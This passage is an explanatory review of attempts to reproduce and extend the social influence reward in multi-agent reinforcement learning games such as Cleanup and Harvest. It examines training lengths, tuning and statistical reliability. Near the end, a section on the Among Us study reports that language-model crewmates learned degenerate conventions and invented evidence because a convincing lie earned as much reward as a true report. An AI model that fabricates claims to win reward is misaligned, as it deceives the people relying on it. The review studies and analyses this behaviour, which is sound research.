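| Listening bias | 88% | 64% | 13.94 |
| Signalling bias | 98% | 84% | 14.22 |
| Both biases | 100% | 94% | 15.14 |

Eccles and colleagues do not report the size of any difference, the influence weights they tried or how thoroughly they tuned them, which limits what the Treasure Hunt comparison can show. The influence reward had needed careful tuning in Cleanup and Harvest. Still, agents learned to communicate in 28% of the Treasure Hunt runs with no bias, so the complete deadlock seen in the digit task cannot fully explain why the influence reward brought no noticeable improvement in Treasure Hunt.

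Eccles and colleagues also tested whether the second agent was listening. In two of the runs with both biases, they waited 100 steps and then replaced all later messages with the symbol most closely associated with one tunnel. In a typical run, the second agent took an average of 36 steps to get near the bottom of that tunnel, compared with 101 when they left the messages alone. In the best run, the time fell from 85 steps to 41. The Cleanup and Harvest experiments lack this kind of evidence, which connects a particular symbol to a particular place and shows that the listener goes there.

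The biases may work less well in social dilemmas. Eccles and colleagues warn that when agents' interests conflict, an agent that signals or listens more readily may be easier to exploit. In Cleanup, though, something close to a listening bias may have contributed to the movement code. The best basic setting rewarded influencees for reacting to the influencer, which would have encouraged them to pay attention to its movements before they meant anything.

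## Have other researchers reproduced the gains?

No one appears to have published an independent rerun of the original experiments with the same learning algorithm, training length and reward schedule. Several groups have instead tried the influence reward with other algorithms, usually PPO, and often with far less training. In Cleanup and Harvest, they mostly found small gains or none.

Failure in a faithful rerun would cast doubt on the scores that Jaques and colleagues reported. If the influence reward fails in a short training run with PPO, the original scores may still be right, but the method works under narrower conditions than they suggest.

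### The public version of the games

DeepMind did not publish the code for the original games. In November 2018, a public repository appeared with new versions of Cleanup and Harvest. Eugene Vinitsky and Natasha Jaques, the lead author of the influence paper, started writing the code, and Joel Leibo, Antonio Castañeda and Edward Hughes helped reproduce the games. Their involvement makes the rules more likely to match the originals, but it also means the code is not an independent reconstruction.

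The repository's README includes a command for training five agents with a model of other agents. However, its only result graphs are for PPO agents with untuned settings, beside the note "As of yet, A3C remains untested." That note was still there in November 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Sequential Social Dilemma Games*, an index entry that copies the README. It also appears in timf34's *Sequential Social Dilemma Games*, one of more than a hundred copies of the repository made by other users. Anyone can therefore run the influence reward in these games, but the README has no benchmark for A3C, the algorithm behind the original results. The maintainers now recommend Melting Pot, a later collection of multi-agent games that DeepMind did publish.

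Researchers who use the public code usually train for far fewer steps than Jaques and colleagues did. For example, *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation*, a 2024 paper on adjusting agents' gradients, trained PPO for 10 million steps in Harvest and 20 million in Cleanup. The original influence experiments ran for 300 to 500 million steps.

Researchers also change the rules. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) uses a 24 by 26 map for Harvest, and in one experiment makes the cleaning beam in Cleanup fail half the time. Results for "Cleanup" in two papers may therefore come from different versions of the game.

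### A thesis on curiosity and influence

In a master's thesis at Utrecht University, *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2020), Heemskerk tried to speed up training in Cleanup and Harvest by combining two kinds of intrinsic reward. Curiosity encourages an agent to explore what it cannot yet predict, and empowerment is the family of rewards that includes social influence. Heemskerk, who also contributed to the public code, compared several types of agent with and without intrinsic rewards.

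Heemskerk found no conclusive evidence that intrinsic rewards significantly changed the results under PPO. PPO also failed in Harvest. Heemskerk cautions that both findings hold only for untuned settings.

This is weak evidence against the influence reward. In the original experiments, the best influence weight was four times as high in Harvest as in Cleanup, so a single untuned weight could easily be too low for one game or too high for the other. Jaques and colleagues chose their published settings for A3C, so using those settings would not solve this problem.

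A result can also be inconclusive when the effect is real. With five runs per method, a standard t-test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about twice the standard deviation between runs. The decentralised version scored 21% higher than plain A3C in Harvest. A comparison with five runs per method would probably miss a gain of that size if scores typically varied by much more than 10% from run to run.

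A social reward can also raise PPO's score in games like Harvest, even with fairly short training, if the reward and settings suit the learner. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), agents estimate one another's rewards instead of observing them, and use the estimates to adjust their own reward. After 7 million frames of training in a version of Harvest, these agents produced 646 apples, compared with 187 for plain PPO. Heemskerk's result still shows that adding an intrinsic reward to the public code without tuning the settings does not reliably produce the gains.

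### Five agents and a million steps

Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023), in *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*, compared influence with other methods by training groups of five agents in both games. They tuned each method with a Bayesian search, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings.

The baseline was independent PPO, in which each agent learns only from its own extrinsic reward. One set of PPO agents also received an influence reward, and another received a curiosity reward. The curiosity agents earned extra reward when their next observation differed from their prediction. A further version rewarded errors in predicting the next reward.

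They also tested methods that share information between agents. In MAPPO, all the agents use the same policy network, and a shared network estimates future reward from the full state of the game. In social value orientation (SVO), each agent has a target for how the others' average reward should compare with its own. Researchers express the target as an angle:

$$\theta_i = \arctan\left(\frac{\text{average reward of the other agents}}{\text{reward of agent } i}\right)$$

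A target of 45° means equal rewards, while a target of 75° means the others' average should be about 3.7 times the agent's own reward. The agent loses reward in proportion to the gap between the actual angle and the target.

In Cleanup, independent PPO had the lowest score. The influence reward scored only marginally higher, about the same as curiosity. MAPPO and both SVO groups scored higher. The best group, by a large margin, had varied SVO targets averaging 75°. Its agents each specialised in either cleaning or picking and did it well. Across groups, the amount of waste agents cleaned had a correlation of 0.88 with the group's reward.

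In Harvest, an SVO group scored highest, but most methods had similar scores, and only MAPPO did much worse. Xiang and colleagues explain the similar scores by calling Harvest a "pure-motive" game, in which every agent has an incentive to harvest sustainably, although Hughes and colleagues designed it as a social dilemma.

#### How close was the test to the original?

Xiang and colleagues rewarded all five agents for influence and note that other designs reward only one or a few. The original decentralised version also rewarded all five agents, used a model of other agents and counted influence only on visible agents, so it is a better comparison for their test than the original basic version, in which only some agents were influencers.

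| | Original decentralised version | Xiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm | A3C | PPO |
| Length of training | 500 million steps | Up to 1 million steps |
| Cleanup episode | 1,000 steps | 2,000 steps |
| Network's memory | LSTM | GRU, a simpler recurrent network |
| Time for influence weight to reach full value | 40 million steps in Cleanup, 226 million in Harvest | No gradual increase described |
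| Reported score | End of training | Best epoch |

The largest difference is the amount of training. A million steps is 0.2% of the original length. Even if Jaques and colleagues counted each of the five agents' actions as a separate step, their agents trained for 100 million steps of the game, a hundred times as long.

If the original influence weight rose in a straight line, it would have reached only 2.5% of its full value after a million steps in Cleanup, and 0.4% in Harvest. At that stage, the original agents were still learning almost entirely from apples and fines. Xiang and colleagues tuned their own weight for the shorter run, which made it a fairer test of influence than the original schedule would have been. But their result doesn't contradict a gain that appeared after hundreds of millions of steps.

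Short training may also explain the similar scores in Harvest. A million steps is 1,000 Harvest episodes. In the early version of the game that Perolat and colleagues studied, agents needed about 900 episodes to become efficient enough to strip the map. That timing may not apply here, because the algorithms and rules differ. Still, many of Xiang and colleagues' agents may not have been skilled enough to create the dilemma that the influence reward is meant to solve.

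The best influence agents in Harvest appeared after 966,000 steps, almost the end of training, so they may still have been improving. In Cleanup, the best ones appeared after 726,000 steps, while the best SVO group needed only 222,000. This supports the narrower conclusion that sharing rewards helped agents learn to cooperate from much less experience. Xiang and colleagues say they trained for so few steps because of limited resources, but also argue that real-world agents need to learn quickly.

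#### How certain are the scores?

Xiang and colleagues evaluated each trained group over five episodes and reported results from the epoch with the best test performance. They don't mention repeating the training with different random seeds. If they trained only one group per method, the error bars show how much that group's score varied between episodes, but not how much scores would vary between training runs. Training can produce very different behavior from one run to the next, so a small difference between influence, curiosity and plain PPO could be due to chance.

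Choosing the best of up to 200 epochs also favours methods whose scores fluctuate more, because a group that cooperates briefly and then stops keeps the score from its best epoch. This selection is more likely to explain the small lead of influence over plain PPO than the large lead of the best SVO group.

Tuning over many settings can still select a bad one if it tries each setting only once or twice. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, plain PPO with a GRU collected only three apples in Cleanup at its selected setting. The paper attributes this to the risk of choosing settings from only two seeds.

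It is also unclear which time steps Xiang and colleagues used to calculate influence. They train the model of other agents to predict current actions from the previous step's actions, but their published reward compares one agent's current action with another's action on the same step. If all the agents act at once, as in the ordinary game, neither action can affect the other. This may be only a mistake in notation, and their public code would show which steps they used.

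### Influence as a baseline for newer methods

Papers that propose other ways to encourage cooperation provide further evidence. Researchers have more reason to tune their own method carefully than to tune its rivals, so a low score for the influence reward in these papers calls for some caution.

#### Comparisons that rely on the original scores

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) introduced LIO, in which agents learn to reward one another for helpful behaviour. It compares LIO with influence only indirectly, through inequity aversion. LIO scored higher than inequity aversion in the paper's experiments, and in published curves for Cleanup, inequity aversion reached about 250 after 160 million steps, while influence reached 200 after 300 million. The paper concludes that LIO compares favourably with influence, provided that both use the same learning algorithm.

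However, the score of 200 belongs to the basic version of influence. The decentralised version reached 392, above inequity aversion, so the same reasoning cannot show whether it would beat LIO. The comparison also combines results from different maps. But its score of about 250 for inequity aversion, taken from the curves of Hughes and colleagues, is close to the 275 that Jaques and colleagues cite, which makes it more likely that the two papers measured scores on the same scale.

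*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* used the influence reward as a baseline in both games, with five random seeds. Its own method encourages agents that behave alike to reward and punish others in similar ways. The baselines either failed to learn to cooperate or cooperated unsteadily. According to the paper, influence can produce cooperation but typically needs 100 million samples, compared with about 5 million for the paper's method.

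The figure of 100 million steps comes from the original influence paper, so it does not independently confirm that influence works after that much training. If the baselines trained for only a few million steps, the experiment shows that agents learn slowly with the influence reward, but not whether they would eventually have succeeded.

#### A tax on antisocial behaviour

In *LOPT*, Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023) used the decentralised influence reward and Heemskerk's combined reward as baselines in Cleanup. Their method adds a central planner that taxes agents whose actions harm the group and rewards those whose actions help it.

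They first tested groups of two. On a 7 by 7 map, most baselines, including plain PPO, came close to the best possible score, so an influence reward could add little. Cooperation is also easier with two agents, because a cleaner has only one competitor for the apples. On a 10 by 10 map, inequity aversion did much worse than influence, but plain PPO also did well.

Hua and colleagues' test with five agents is closer to the original. It used an 18 by 25 map and episodes of 1,000 steps, although they set the base probability of apple growth at 0.05 rather than the original game's 0.125. LOPT did better than plain PPO, influence and Heemskerk's reward. They discuss these three baselines as a group and do not mention a gain from influence over plain PPO.

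All methods in the five-agent test used an initial learning rate of 0.00126 and an entropy bonus of 0.00176. These are the values Jaques and colleagues found in Cleanup for basic A3C agents that observed others' actions but received no influence reward. Hua and colleagues call their settings tuned, but they list no weight for the influence reward, which was one of the most important settings in the original experiments. Their planner also observes the whole map and every agent's reward, while a decentralised influence agent observes only its own surroundings. LOPT's lead is therefore weak evidence of how well influence works among agents without a central planner.

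#### A test with a closer relative of A3C

Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, used A2C instead of PPO. A2C is a variant of A3C that updates parallel copies of an agent together rather than separately, so the choice of algorithm is a less likely explanation for poor results for influence here.

The LASE method lets each agent give part of its reward to others whose actions have helped it. The LASE paper compared it with the influence reward, inequity aversion, LIO and plain A2C, using five seeds for the main learning curves. In a small version of Cleanup with four agents, the influence reward hardly raised the group's reward.

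This version differs a good deal from the original. The map is 8 by 8, an episode lasts 100 steps, and there are no beams, so an agent has to stand on waste to clean it. Agents see a 5 by 5 area, so an agent would often have had few others to influence if the influence baseline counted only visible agents, as the original decentralised version did.

Kong and colleagues also tested groups of eight on larger maps, in Cleanup and a snowdrift game. Clearing a snowdrift gives every agent 6 points and takes 4 from the agent that clears it. The table shows the total reward for each method.

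| Method | Cleanup, eight agents | Snowdrift game, eight agents |
|---|---|---|
| Plain A2C | 0.1 | 135.0 |
| Influence | 3.5 | 207.5 |
| LIO | 1.3 | 20.3 |
| Inequity aversion | 20.8 | 227.8 |
| LASE | 56.5 | 232.6 |

In Cleanup, influence scored about 26 times as much as plain A2C, but this was still less than half an apple per agent per 150-step episode. Inequity aversion scored nearly six times as much as influence. This reverses the original ranking in Cleanup, where the decentralised version scored higher.

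Influence did better in the snowdrift game, where it scored 54% more than plain A2C and came within 11% of LASE. If the payoffs were the same as in the smaller game, each cleared snowdrift added 44 points to the group's total. The influence agents would then have cleared about 4.7 of the 12 snowdrifts on average, compared with 3.1 for plain A2C.

This is some of the best evidence that the idea works beyond the original experiments, but the dilemma is milder than in Cleanup. An agent that clears a snowdrift still gains 2 points overall, so it is better off clearing it than leaving it, whereas cleaning the river in Cleanup brings no direct reward. Kong and colleagues give no uncertainty intervals for the eight-agent scores, so it is unclear how reliable the 54% gain is.

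The results for LIO show how much baseline scores can depend on the set-up. LIO beat inequity aversion in Cleanup in its own paper, but it scored far below inequity aversion in the eight-agent games and well below plain A2C in the snowdrift game. Kong and colleagues attribute the low scores to LIO's need for manually chosen settings. Hua and colleagues also found that LIO failed to learn efficient behaviour in two-agent Cleanup when agents could rotate, which the original LIO experiments had not allowed. The influence reward may also be sensitive to the set-up. Kong and colleagues do not list the influence weight they used, so their low Cleanup score could reflect a poor setting as well as a weakness of the reward.

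### Recent benchmarks leave influence out

Later surveys add little independent evidence. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) reports that social influence improved coordination, communication and collective return, but these are the original paper's findings.

SocialJax, which Guo and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, would be a natural place for a new test. Joel Leibo co-authored both SocialJax and the original influence paper. However, none of the SocialJax baselines rewards influence. They are PPO with individual or shared rewards, MAPPO, SVO and a method in which agents exchange part of their rewards.

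Some SocialJax results suggest why a new comparison would be useful. In all three of its Harvest maps, SVO encouraged altruism that could make agents less efficient at collecting apples. Guo and colleagues also found that agents in two of the maps did well when they exchanged 75% of their rewards, while those in the open map needed to exchange all of them. An influence reward doesn't require agents to exchange rewards, but these experiments don't show whether it would do better or worse.

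Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) also leave open whether the gains can be reproduced. In *Fairness over Equality*, they studied social dilemmas in which agents face different payoffs for the same behaviour. They tested inequity aversion and social value orientation (SVO), and mention a reward based on models of other agents only as earlier work.

Demir and colleagues' main finding is that methods based on equal rewards can misjudge who is cooperating. An agent with a naturally lower payoff may appear to be treated unfairly even when everyone cooperates, and the penalty for inequality can then push it to defect. They reduce the problem by measuring each agent's reward against its own past minimum and maximum. The influence reward never compares agents' payoffs, so it should avoid this mistake, though it could still fail for other reasons. An experiment with unequal agents would be a good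 way to test whether not using others' rewards is an advantage in practice.

Other methods are also starting to share that advantage. Demir and colleagues replaced global information about rewards with local feedback and found that their fairness methods did about as well as before. The agents in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* also don't observe others' rewards, although the paper's version of inequity aversion earned nothing in Cleanup with feed-forward networks, which have no memory. A new test of influence would therefore need to include these methods as well as the 2018 version of inequity aversion.

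According to Guo and colleagues, training in SocialJax is at least 50 times as fast as with the standard Melting Pot baselines. This makes it much more practical to train influence agents for hundreds of millions of steps with many random seeds. For a faithful rerun, however, researchers would have to add A3C to SocialJax and restore the original game rules.

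## How have later researchers changed the reward?

An agent can earn the original influence reward even if the change in another agent's behaviour benefits nobody, as *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out. Most later versions therefore reward a particular kind of influence, such as influence that raises another agent's expected reward. Several of them scored higher than the original in direct comparisons, but in most of those comparisons the agents shared a single reward, which removes the conflict of interest that makes Cleanup and Harvest difficult.

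### Influence on what others can reach

*Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) addresses team rewards that agents rarely find by exploring separately. In the paper's game Pass, two agents start in one half of a maze, and a door leads to the other half. The door stays open only while an agent stands on one of two switches, one in each half. One agent must hold the door open while the other goes through, and the second must then hold it open for the first from the far side. The team receives a reward of 1,000 once both agents are through, and nothing before that.

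The original reward could miss this kind of help. If an agent tries the doorway whether or not its partner is on the switch, the partner has not changed its choice of action, although the open door lets it through. Wang and colleagues therefore measure influence on the other agent's next *state*, such as its position. Their first reward, EITI (exploration via information-theoretic influence), is

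$$\log\frac{p(s_2' \mid s_1, s_2, a_1, a_2)}{p(s_2' \mid s_2, a_2)}$$

Here $s_1$ and $a_1$ are the influencer's state and action, $s_2$ and $a_2$ are the other agent's, and $s_2'$ is the other agent's next state. The denominator averages over the influencer's usual states and actions. Suppose the second agent walks into the doorway, and the door has been open 10% of the time when it does this. An influencer on the switch raises the chance of getting through from 0.1 to 1, so it earns a reward of ln 10, or 2.30.

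EITI gives the same reward for opening a door to an empty room. The second reward, EDTI (exploration via decision-theoretic influence), also takes into account what the other agent stands to gain:

$$u_2 + \gamma\left(1 - \frac{p(s_2' \mid s_2, a_2)}{p(s_2' \mid s_1, s_2, a_1, a_2)}\right)V_2(s')$$

The term $u_2$ is the second agent's curiosity bonus for unfamiliar states, γ is the discount factor, and $V_2(s')$ is the reward the second agent can expect after this step. In the doorway example, the bracket equals 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the influencer earns 90% of the discounted reward the second agent can expect beyond the door. That reward is close to zero if the room is empty and familiar.

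In a second maze, only one of three doors led to the reward. After 7,400 updates, the EITI agents still treated all three doors alike, while the EDTI agents favoured the useful one and scored higher. EITI did better where every interaction was useful, because it did not first need good estimates of future reward.

Wang and colleagues compared EITI and EDTI with the original influence reward plus a curiosity bonus, training every method with PPO and five random seeds. Agents trained with the original reward did not solve Pass. In another game, Push-Box, two agents have to push a heavy box to a wall together. All the earlier methods struggled to earn any reward there. EITI and EDTI did much better, because the box moves only when both agents push, and each agent earns influence reward when the box moves.

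These games are all fully cooperative. Even Island, which Wang and colleagues adapted from the Stag Hunt, is not a social dilemma in this form, because the whole team receives every reward. Two agents can collect treasures worth 10 each or fight a beast together for 300. An agent that fights the beast risks losing health, but its partner cannot gain by exploiting it.

### Influence that leads to discoveries

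Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues (2025), in *PIMAEX*, combined influence with curiosity in groups whose agents send one another symbols, as in the original message experiment. The reward for a sender j is

$$r_j = \sum_{k \neq j}\big[\alpha\, PI_{j\to k} + \beta\, PI_{j\to k}\, r_k + \gamma\, VI_{j\to k}\big]$$

*PI* (policy influence) is how much j's message changed agent k's policy, and *VI* (value influence) is how much it changed the future reward k expects. $r_k$ is the reward k receives, and α, β and γ are weights, so γ is not the discount factor here. The β term is new, while Kölle and colleagues describe the α term as essentially the original influence reward and the γ term as comparable to the approach of Wang and colleagues.

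They tested one term at a time. In the best β version, $r_k$ was k's curiosity reward, and they measured influence by pointwise mutual information, which can be negative. If a message triples the probability of the action k then takes, and that action earns k a curiosity reward of 0.5, the sender earns 0.5 × ln 3 ≈ 0.55. If the message had instead cut the probability to a third and k had taken the action anyway, the sender would have lost 0.55. The term therefore rewards a sender for steering others towards discoveries.

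Kölle and colleagues also calculate the marginal policy in the α term differently from the original. They average over all the messages the sender did *not* send, giving each the same weight. How often the sender uses a message therefore no longer matters, so a rare message has no built-in advantage over a common one. The reward also loses its upper limit of ln(1/p), which depended on including the actual message in the average.

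#### Is Consume/Explore a social dilemma?

The test game, Consume/Explore, has four agents and lasts 5,000 steps. Each agent has a production line that initially delivers one item every ten steps. On each step, an agent can consume an item for a reward of 1, explore, or do nothing. Exploring brings no immediate reward, but every 2,000 successful attempts raise every agent's production by one item per delivery, up to five. An attempt is certain to succeed only if at least two agents explore at once.

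An agent gives up almost no reward by exploring under the settings Kölle and colleagues used, although they call the game a sequential social dilemma. It needs one step in ten to consume everything it receives at the lowest production level, and only five in ten at the highest. Failed exploration carries no penalty. Four agents that never explore can consume about 2,000 items in total, while four that explore on every free step would consume about 7,500. An agent gains no extra reward by leaving exploration to others, whereas an agent in Cleanup does gain by avoiding the river. The difficulty is learning that thousands of unrewarded actions will eventually raise production.

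Plain PPO agents failed to learn this, and their returns fell during training. Agents with a curiosity reward did better, and all three influence versions did better still. The β agents had the highest returns and varied least between episodes. The α agents explored most within an episode, although they had no share in the others' discoveries.

The α result modestly supports the original reward in a new game, since influence plus curiosity did better than curiosity alone. The support is only modest because Kölle and colleagues used three seeds per method, and because the agents with curiosity alone apparently had no message channel, which could account for part of the gain. The influence agents also used a weight of 2.752, the value Jaques and colleagues had found for messages in Cleanup, so tuning the weight for this game might have changed the ranking.

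### Influence that depends on the situation

An agent can affect another only in certain situations, for example when the two are close together. Du, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for getting into such situations. Their method, SCIC, measures how much agent i's possible actions matter to agent j's next state:

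$$CI^{ij} = I(S^j_{t+1};\, A^i_t \mid s^i_t)$$

Du and colleagues measure influence as the mutual information between agent i's action and agent j's next state, given i's situation. They sum this over all the other agents, multiply it by a small weight and add it to the team's reward. To calculate it, they assume that agent i chooses each of its actions with equal probability, whatever its actual policy is.

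In the earlier worked example, an influencer that moved a fifth of the time earned 0.917 for a move and 0.081 for a stay. Under SCIC, if the other agent's reaction determines its next position, the reward is 0.368 for either action, even if the influencer moves less often or always moves. The influencer therefore has no incentive to favour rare actions and can behave predictably without losing reward.

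One drawback is that, unlike the KL divergence, the SCIC reward doesn't identify which action had an effect. It encourages an agent to reach situations where it can influence others, but the agent has to learn what to do there from the game's reward. The formula also doesn't distinguish help from obstruction. Du and colleagues' example of strong influence is a robot that is close to another and in its path, where it could easily get in the other's way.

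*Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had already tested the idea on a single simulated robot arm, which was rewarded only for influencing an object. After 2,000 episodes, the arm had learned to grasp the object, lift it and hold it in the air. This result is little evidence about groups, because an object has no interests of its own.

Du and colleagues tested SCIC with three to five agents in three fully cooperative tasks: chasing prey, each reaching a different landmark, and spacing themselves evenly along a line. SCIC scored higher than the original influence reward in every task and at every group size, although its lead over the other methods was small when four agents chased prey. In the chasing task, the original reward also scored below MADDPG, the learning algorithm SCIC is built on.

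Du and colleagues plot these results as curves and don't describe repeating the training with different seeds, so it is hard to judge the size or reliability of the lead. They also tested one part of the method separately by replacing the equally likely actions with actions from the agents' past experience, and SCIC did worse. Past actions come from a mixture of older policies, which makes them a poor substitute for an intervention. The choice of weight also mattered, and 0.01 worked best of the five values they tried, which ranged from 0 to 0.5.

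### Influence that brings teammates closer to a target

Fayad and Ibrahim (2021), in *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents*, object that the original reward ignores the quality of influence. They give one agent, the influencer, the additional goal of narrowing the gap between its teammates' current behaviour and their targets. With n agents, the gap is

$$F = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\big(Q_i(x,a) - y_i\big)^2\right], \qquad y_i = r_i + \gamma\, Q_i^{\text{target}}(x',a')$$

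$Q_i(x,a)$ estimates the future reward teammate $i$ will collect if the group takes actions $a$ in situation $x$. The target $y_i$ updates that estimate with the reward $i$ has just received and the estimated value of the next situation. To measure how the influencer's action affects the gap between estimate and target, the program copies each teammate's value network, trains the copy on experiences in which the influencer repeatedly takes that action, and then measures how far the copy's estimates are from their targets.

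However, the gap can be small even when teammates earn little. If a teammate's estimate is 10 and its target is 12, the squared gap is 4. If a teammate earns nothing and expects nothing, the gap is 0, the best possible value. Minimising F makes teammates' rewards match their estimates, so the influencer still depends on the game's own reward to make those rewards high.

Fayad and Ibrahim compared their method with the original reward and with EITI and EDTI in two fully cooperative games, Push-Box and Secret Room. In Secret Room, two agents have to open a door and reach a target room together. The table gives rounded averages over ten runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

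| Method | Secret Room, success rate | Push-Box, team performance |
|---|---|---|
| Fayad and Ibrahim | 68% (4 points) | 147 (34) |
| EITI | 46% (6 points) | 75 (79) |
| EDTI | 34% (2 points) | 136 (45) |
| Original influence reward | 25% (10 points) | 87 (66) |

If the deviations are between runs, the lead over the original reward is very unlikely to be due to chance in Secret Room and fairly unlikely to be in Push-Box. In Push-Box, the method did not clearly beat EDTI, and its average was also low. Moving the box to the wall earns 1,000, so if team performance means reward per episode, even the best agents succeeded in only about 15% of episodes.

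The older methods rank differently here than in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Wang and colleagues found that EDTI beat EITI in their three-door maze, but here EITI did better in Secret Room. They also found EITI far ahead of all the earlier methods in Push-Box, but here it did slightly worse than the original influence reward. These rankings evidently depend a good deal on implementation and training, which is a reason not to rely heavily on any one of them.

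The new method also includes rewards for unfamiliar behaviour, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the influence function. In a separate test that gives a better idea of this effect, three agents had to spread out over three landmarks. Adding the influence function halved collisions, from 0.375 to 0.185 per episode, and brought agents 16% closer to the landmarks. With six agents, collisions fell by 18%, but their distance from the landmarks barely changed.

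### Rewarding predictability

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *ELIGN*, took almost the opposite approach to influence. An agent whose every action is predictable may earn no influence reward, but ELIGN rewards an agent for doing what its neighbours expect:

$$r_i = -\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} \big\| o'_{ij} - f_i(o_{ij}, a_i) \big\|$$

$N(i)$ is the set of agents within i's view, including i itself. The part of i's observation that j can also see is $o_{ij}$, and $o'_{ij}$ is the same part one step later. The function $f_i$ is a network that predicts the next observation. The reward increases as the prediction becomes more accurate, up to a maximum of zero. Agent i has no access to its neighbours' networks, so the formula replaces their expectations with i's own predictions, limited to what each neighbour can see.

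Predictability helps when agents have to divide up a task. If two agents are heading for two landmarks and one reliably goes to the nearer landmark, the other can take the second. Ma and colleagues saw this in their navigation task, where agents without the reward tended to converge on the same landmark.

With three agents, the average score in that task was 139 without an intrinsic reward and 141 with ELIGN. Agents that only had to match their *own* expectations scored 156, so the neighbours' viewpoint added little or nothing. The standard errors were 5 to 14 points, so even the difference between 156 and 139 could be due to chance. In a task with four agents of different sizes and speeds, the score was 312 with ELIGN and 284 without it. With six such agents, those rewarded for curiosity scored higher than those using ELIGN, perhaps because so many different teammates were harder to predict.

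Ma and colleagues reversed the sign of the reward for games with opponents, so that agents earned it by surprising their opponents. In a game where two agents defend a landmark against two opponents, the change raised the score from 4.6 to 19.5.

Ma and colleagues tested ELIGN on fully cooperative tasks and contests between teams, but not on social dilemmas. They compared it with curiosity rewards but not with the influence reward, so it is not known which of the two would do better. In Cleanup, rewarding predictability could help agents settle who cleans and who picks apples, but it could equally lead to a habit in which nobody cleans, since an agent that always stays in the field is easy to predict.

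### Messages between language models

In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) used a form of influence to train language models to hold useful discussions. They tested this in a simplified version of the video game Among Us, with four crewmates and one imposter. The crewmates complete tasks in a small grid of rooms while the imposter tries to kill them. When a crewmate finds a body, the players discuss what they have seen and vote on whom to eject.

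Between messages, the program asks each crewmate whom it would vote for and records the probabilities. The reward for a message is

$$r_t = B_t - B_{t'}, \qquad B_t = \sum_{k} \pi^k(q \mid \tau_t^k)$$

$B_t$ is the sum of the probabilities that the living crewmates assign to the true imposter, q, based on everything each has seen and heard, $\tau_t^k$. $B_{t'}$ is the same sum before the message. The paper does not cite the original influence reward, and its reward is calculated differently, by comparing beliefs before and after the message without averaging over other messages the speaker could have sent.

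The reward also depends on the direction of the change. Suppose a listener gives the true imposter a probability of 0.25. A message that raises it to 0.60 earns 0.35, and one that lowers it to 0.05 loses 0.20. The KL divergence from the earlier belief would be positive in both cases, at about 0.27 and 0.14, so misleading the listener would also earn a reward. But distinguishing the two cases requires giving the training program the right answer. The original reward can be calculated without it, so researchers can apply that reward to games where no single fact determines what a good message is.

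Sarkar and colleagues also trained the crewmates to listen, by rewarding accurate predictions of the imposter's identity after each message. With rewards for both speaking and listening, the crewmates won twice as often as with ordinary reinforcement learning, over three training runs. Most of the gain came from listening. Models trained only to listen and play already shared their suspicions in discussion. These models started out knowing a language, whereas the agents in Cleanup and Harvest had to give meaning to arbitrary symbols.

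The crewmates win or lose together, so the game is a contest between two sides, not a social dilemma. Training still produced some unhelpful conventions. When all the crewmates learned at once, they sometimes stopped talking and voted out the only player who spoke, the imposter. They won almost every game this way against an imposter that had not adapted. Sarkar and colleagues prevented this convention by keeping one crewmate's policy fixed.

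Even in the final version, crewmates sometimes invented evidence against the imposter. The reward depends on whether a message moves votes towards the imposter, so a crewmate can get as much reward for a convincing lie as for a true report.

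## Why would rewarding influence produce cooperation?

Later researchers added conditions to the influence reward because the original formula has no term for anyone else's welfare. It compares two sets of probabilities for another agent's next action, without including the result of that action. In the earlier worked example, a move earned the influencer 0.917 because it made the other agent likely to go up. The influencer would earn the same whether going up led the other agent to an apple or into a fining beam. So any link with cooperation must come from the games, the training or the way other agents respond.

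### Help and harm earn the same reward

Jaques and colleagues start their case for the reward by arguing that coordination requires influence, since two agents moving an object together have to respond to each other. But two agents fighting over an object also respond to each other. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that "it may be possible to influence another agent in a non-cooperative way", and that the outcome may depend on the game and on how the designer balances influence against the game's own reward.

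A version of the Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates the problem with numbers. One player moves first and cooperates half the time, and a partner sees the move before replying. The payoffs are the same as before: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 for a lone defector, while the other player gets 0.

| Partner's habit | Influence reward for either move | Average payoff for cooperating | Average payoff for defecting |
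|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the first player 90% of the time | 0.368 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Does the opposite 90% of the time | 0.368 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| Cooperates half the time regardless | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The influence reward is the same whether the partner copies the first player's move or does the opposite, even though copying gives a selfish first player good reason to cooperate and doing the opposite gives it good reason to defect.

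The formula gives agents some incentive to leave a state where everybody defects, because rare actions can earn more. If the first player cooperates only 5% of the time and the partner usually copies, cooperating earns 1.46 nats of influence and defecting earns 0.007. In a group where nobody cleans the river, the reward could encourage an agent to try cleaning if others react immediately. But a rare defector among cooperators can earn the same extra reward, so the formula favours a mixture of the two actions.

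Agents in Cleanup and Harvest can also influence others by hurting them with a fining beam, because the penalty for being hit gives agents a strong incentive to avoid it. With the best influence weight for the decentralised version in Harvest, a shot that adds 0.40 nats of influence offsets the point the shooter loses by firing. That is less than half of what the move in the worked example earned. Jaques and colleagues do not report how often their agents fired, but occasional hits could have deterred over-picking, as they did in groups with inequity aversion.

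The choice of settings may also have made influence look more cooperative than it is. If Jaques and colleagues chose the settings with the highest collective reward, they would have discarded those under which agents influenced one another in harmful ways. The published results would then show that influence can help a group under suitable settings, but not that it usually does.

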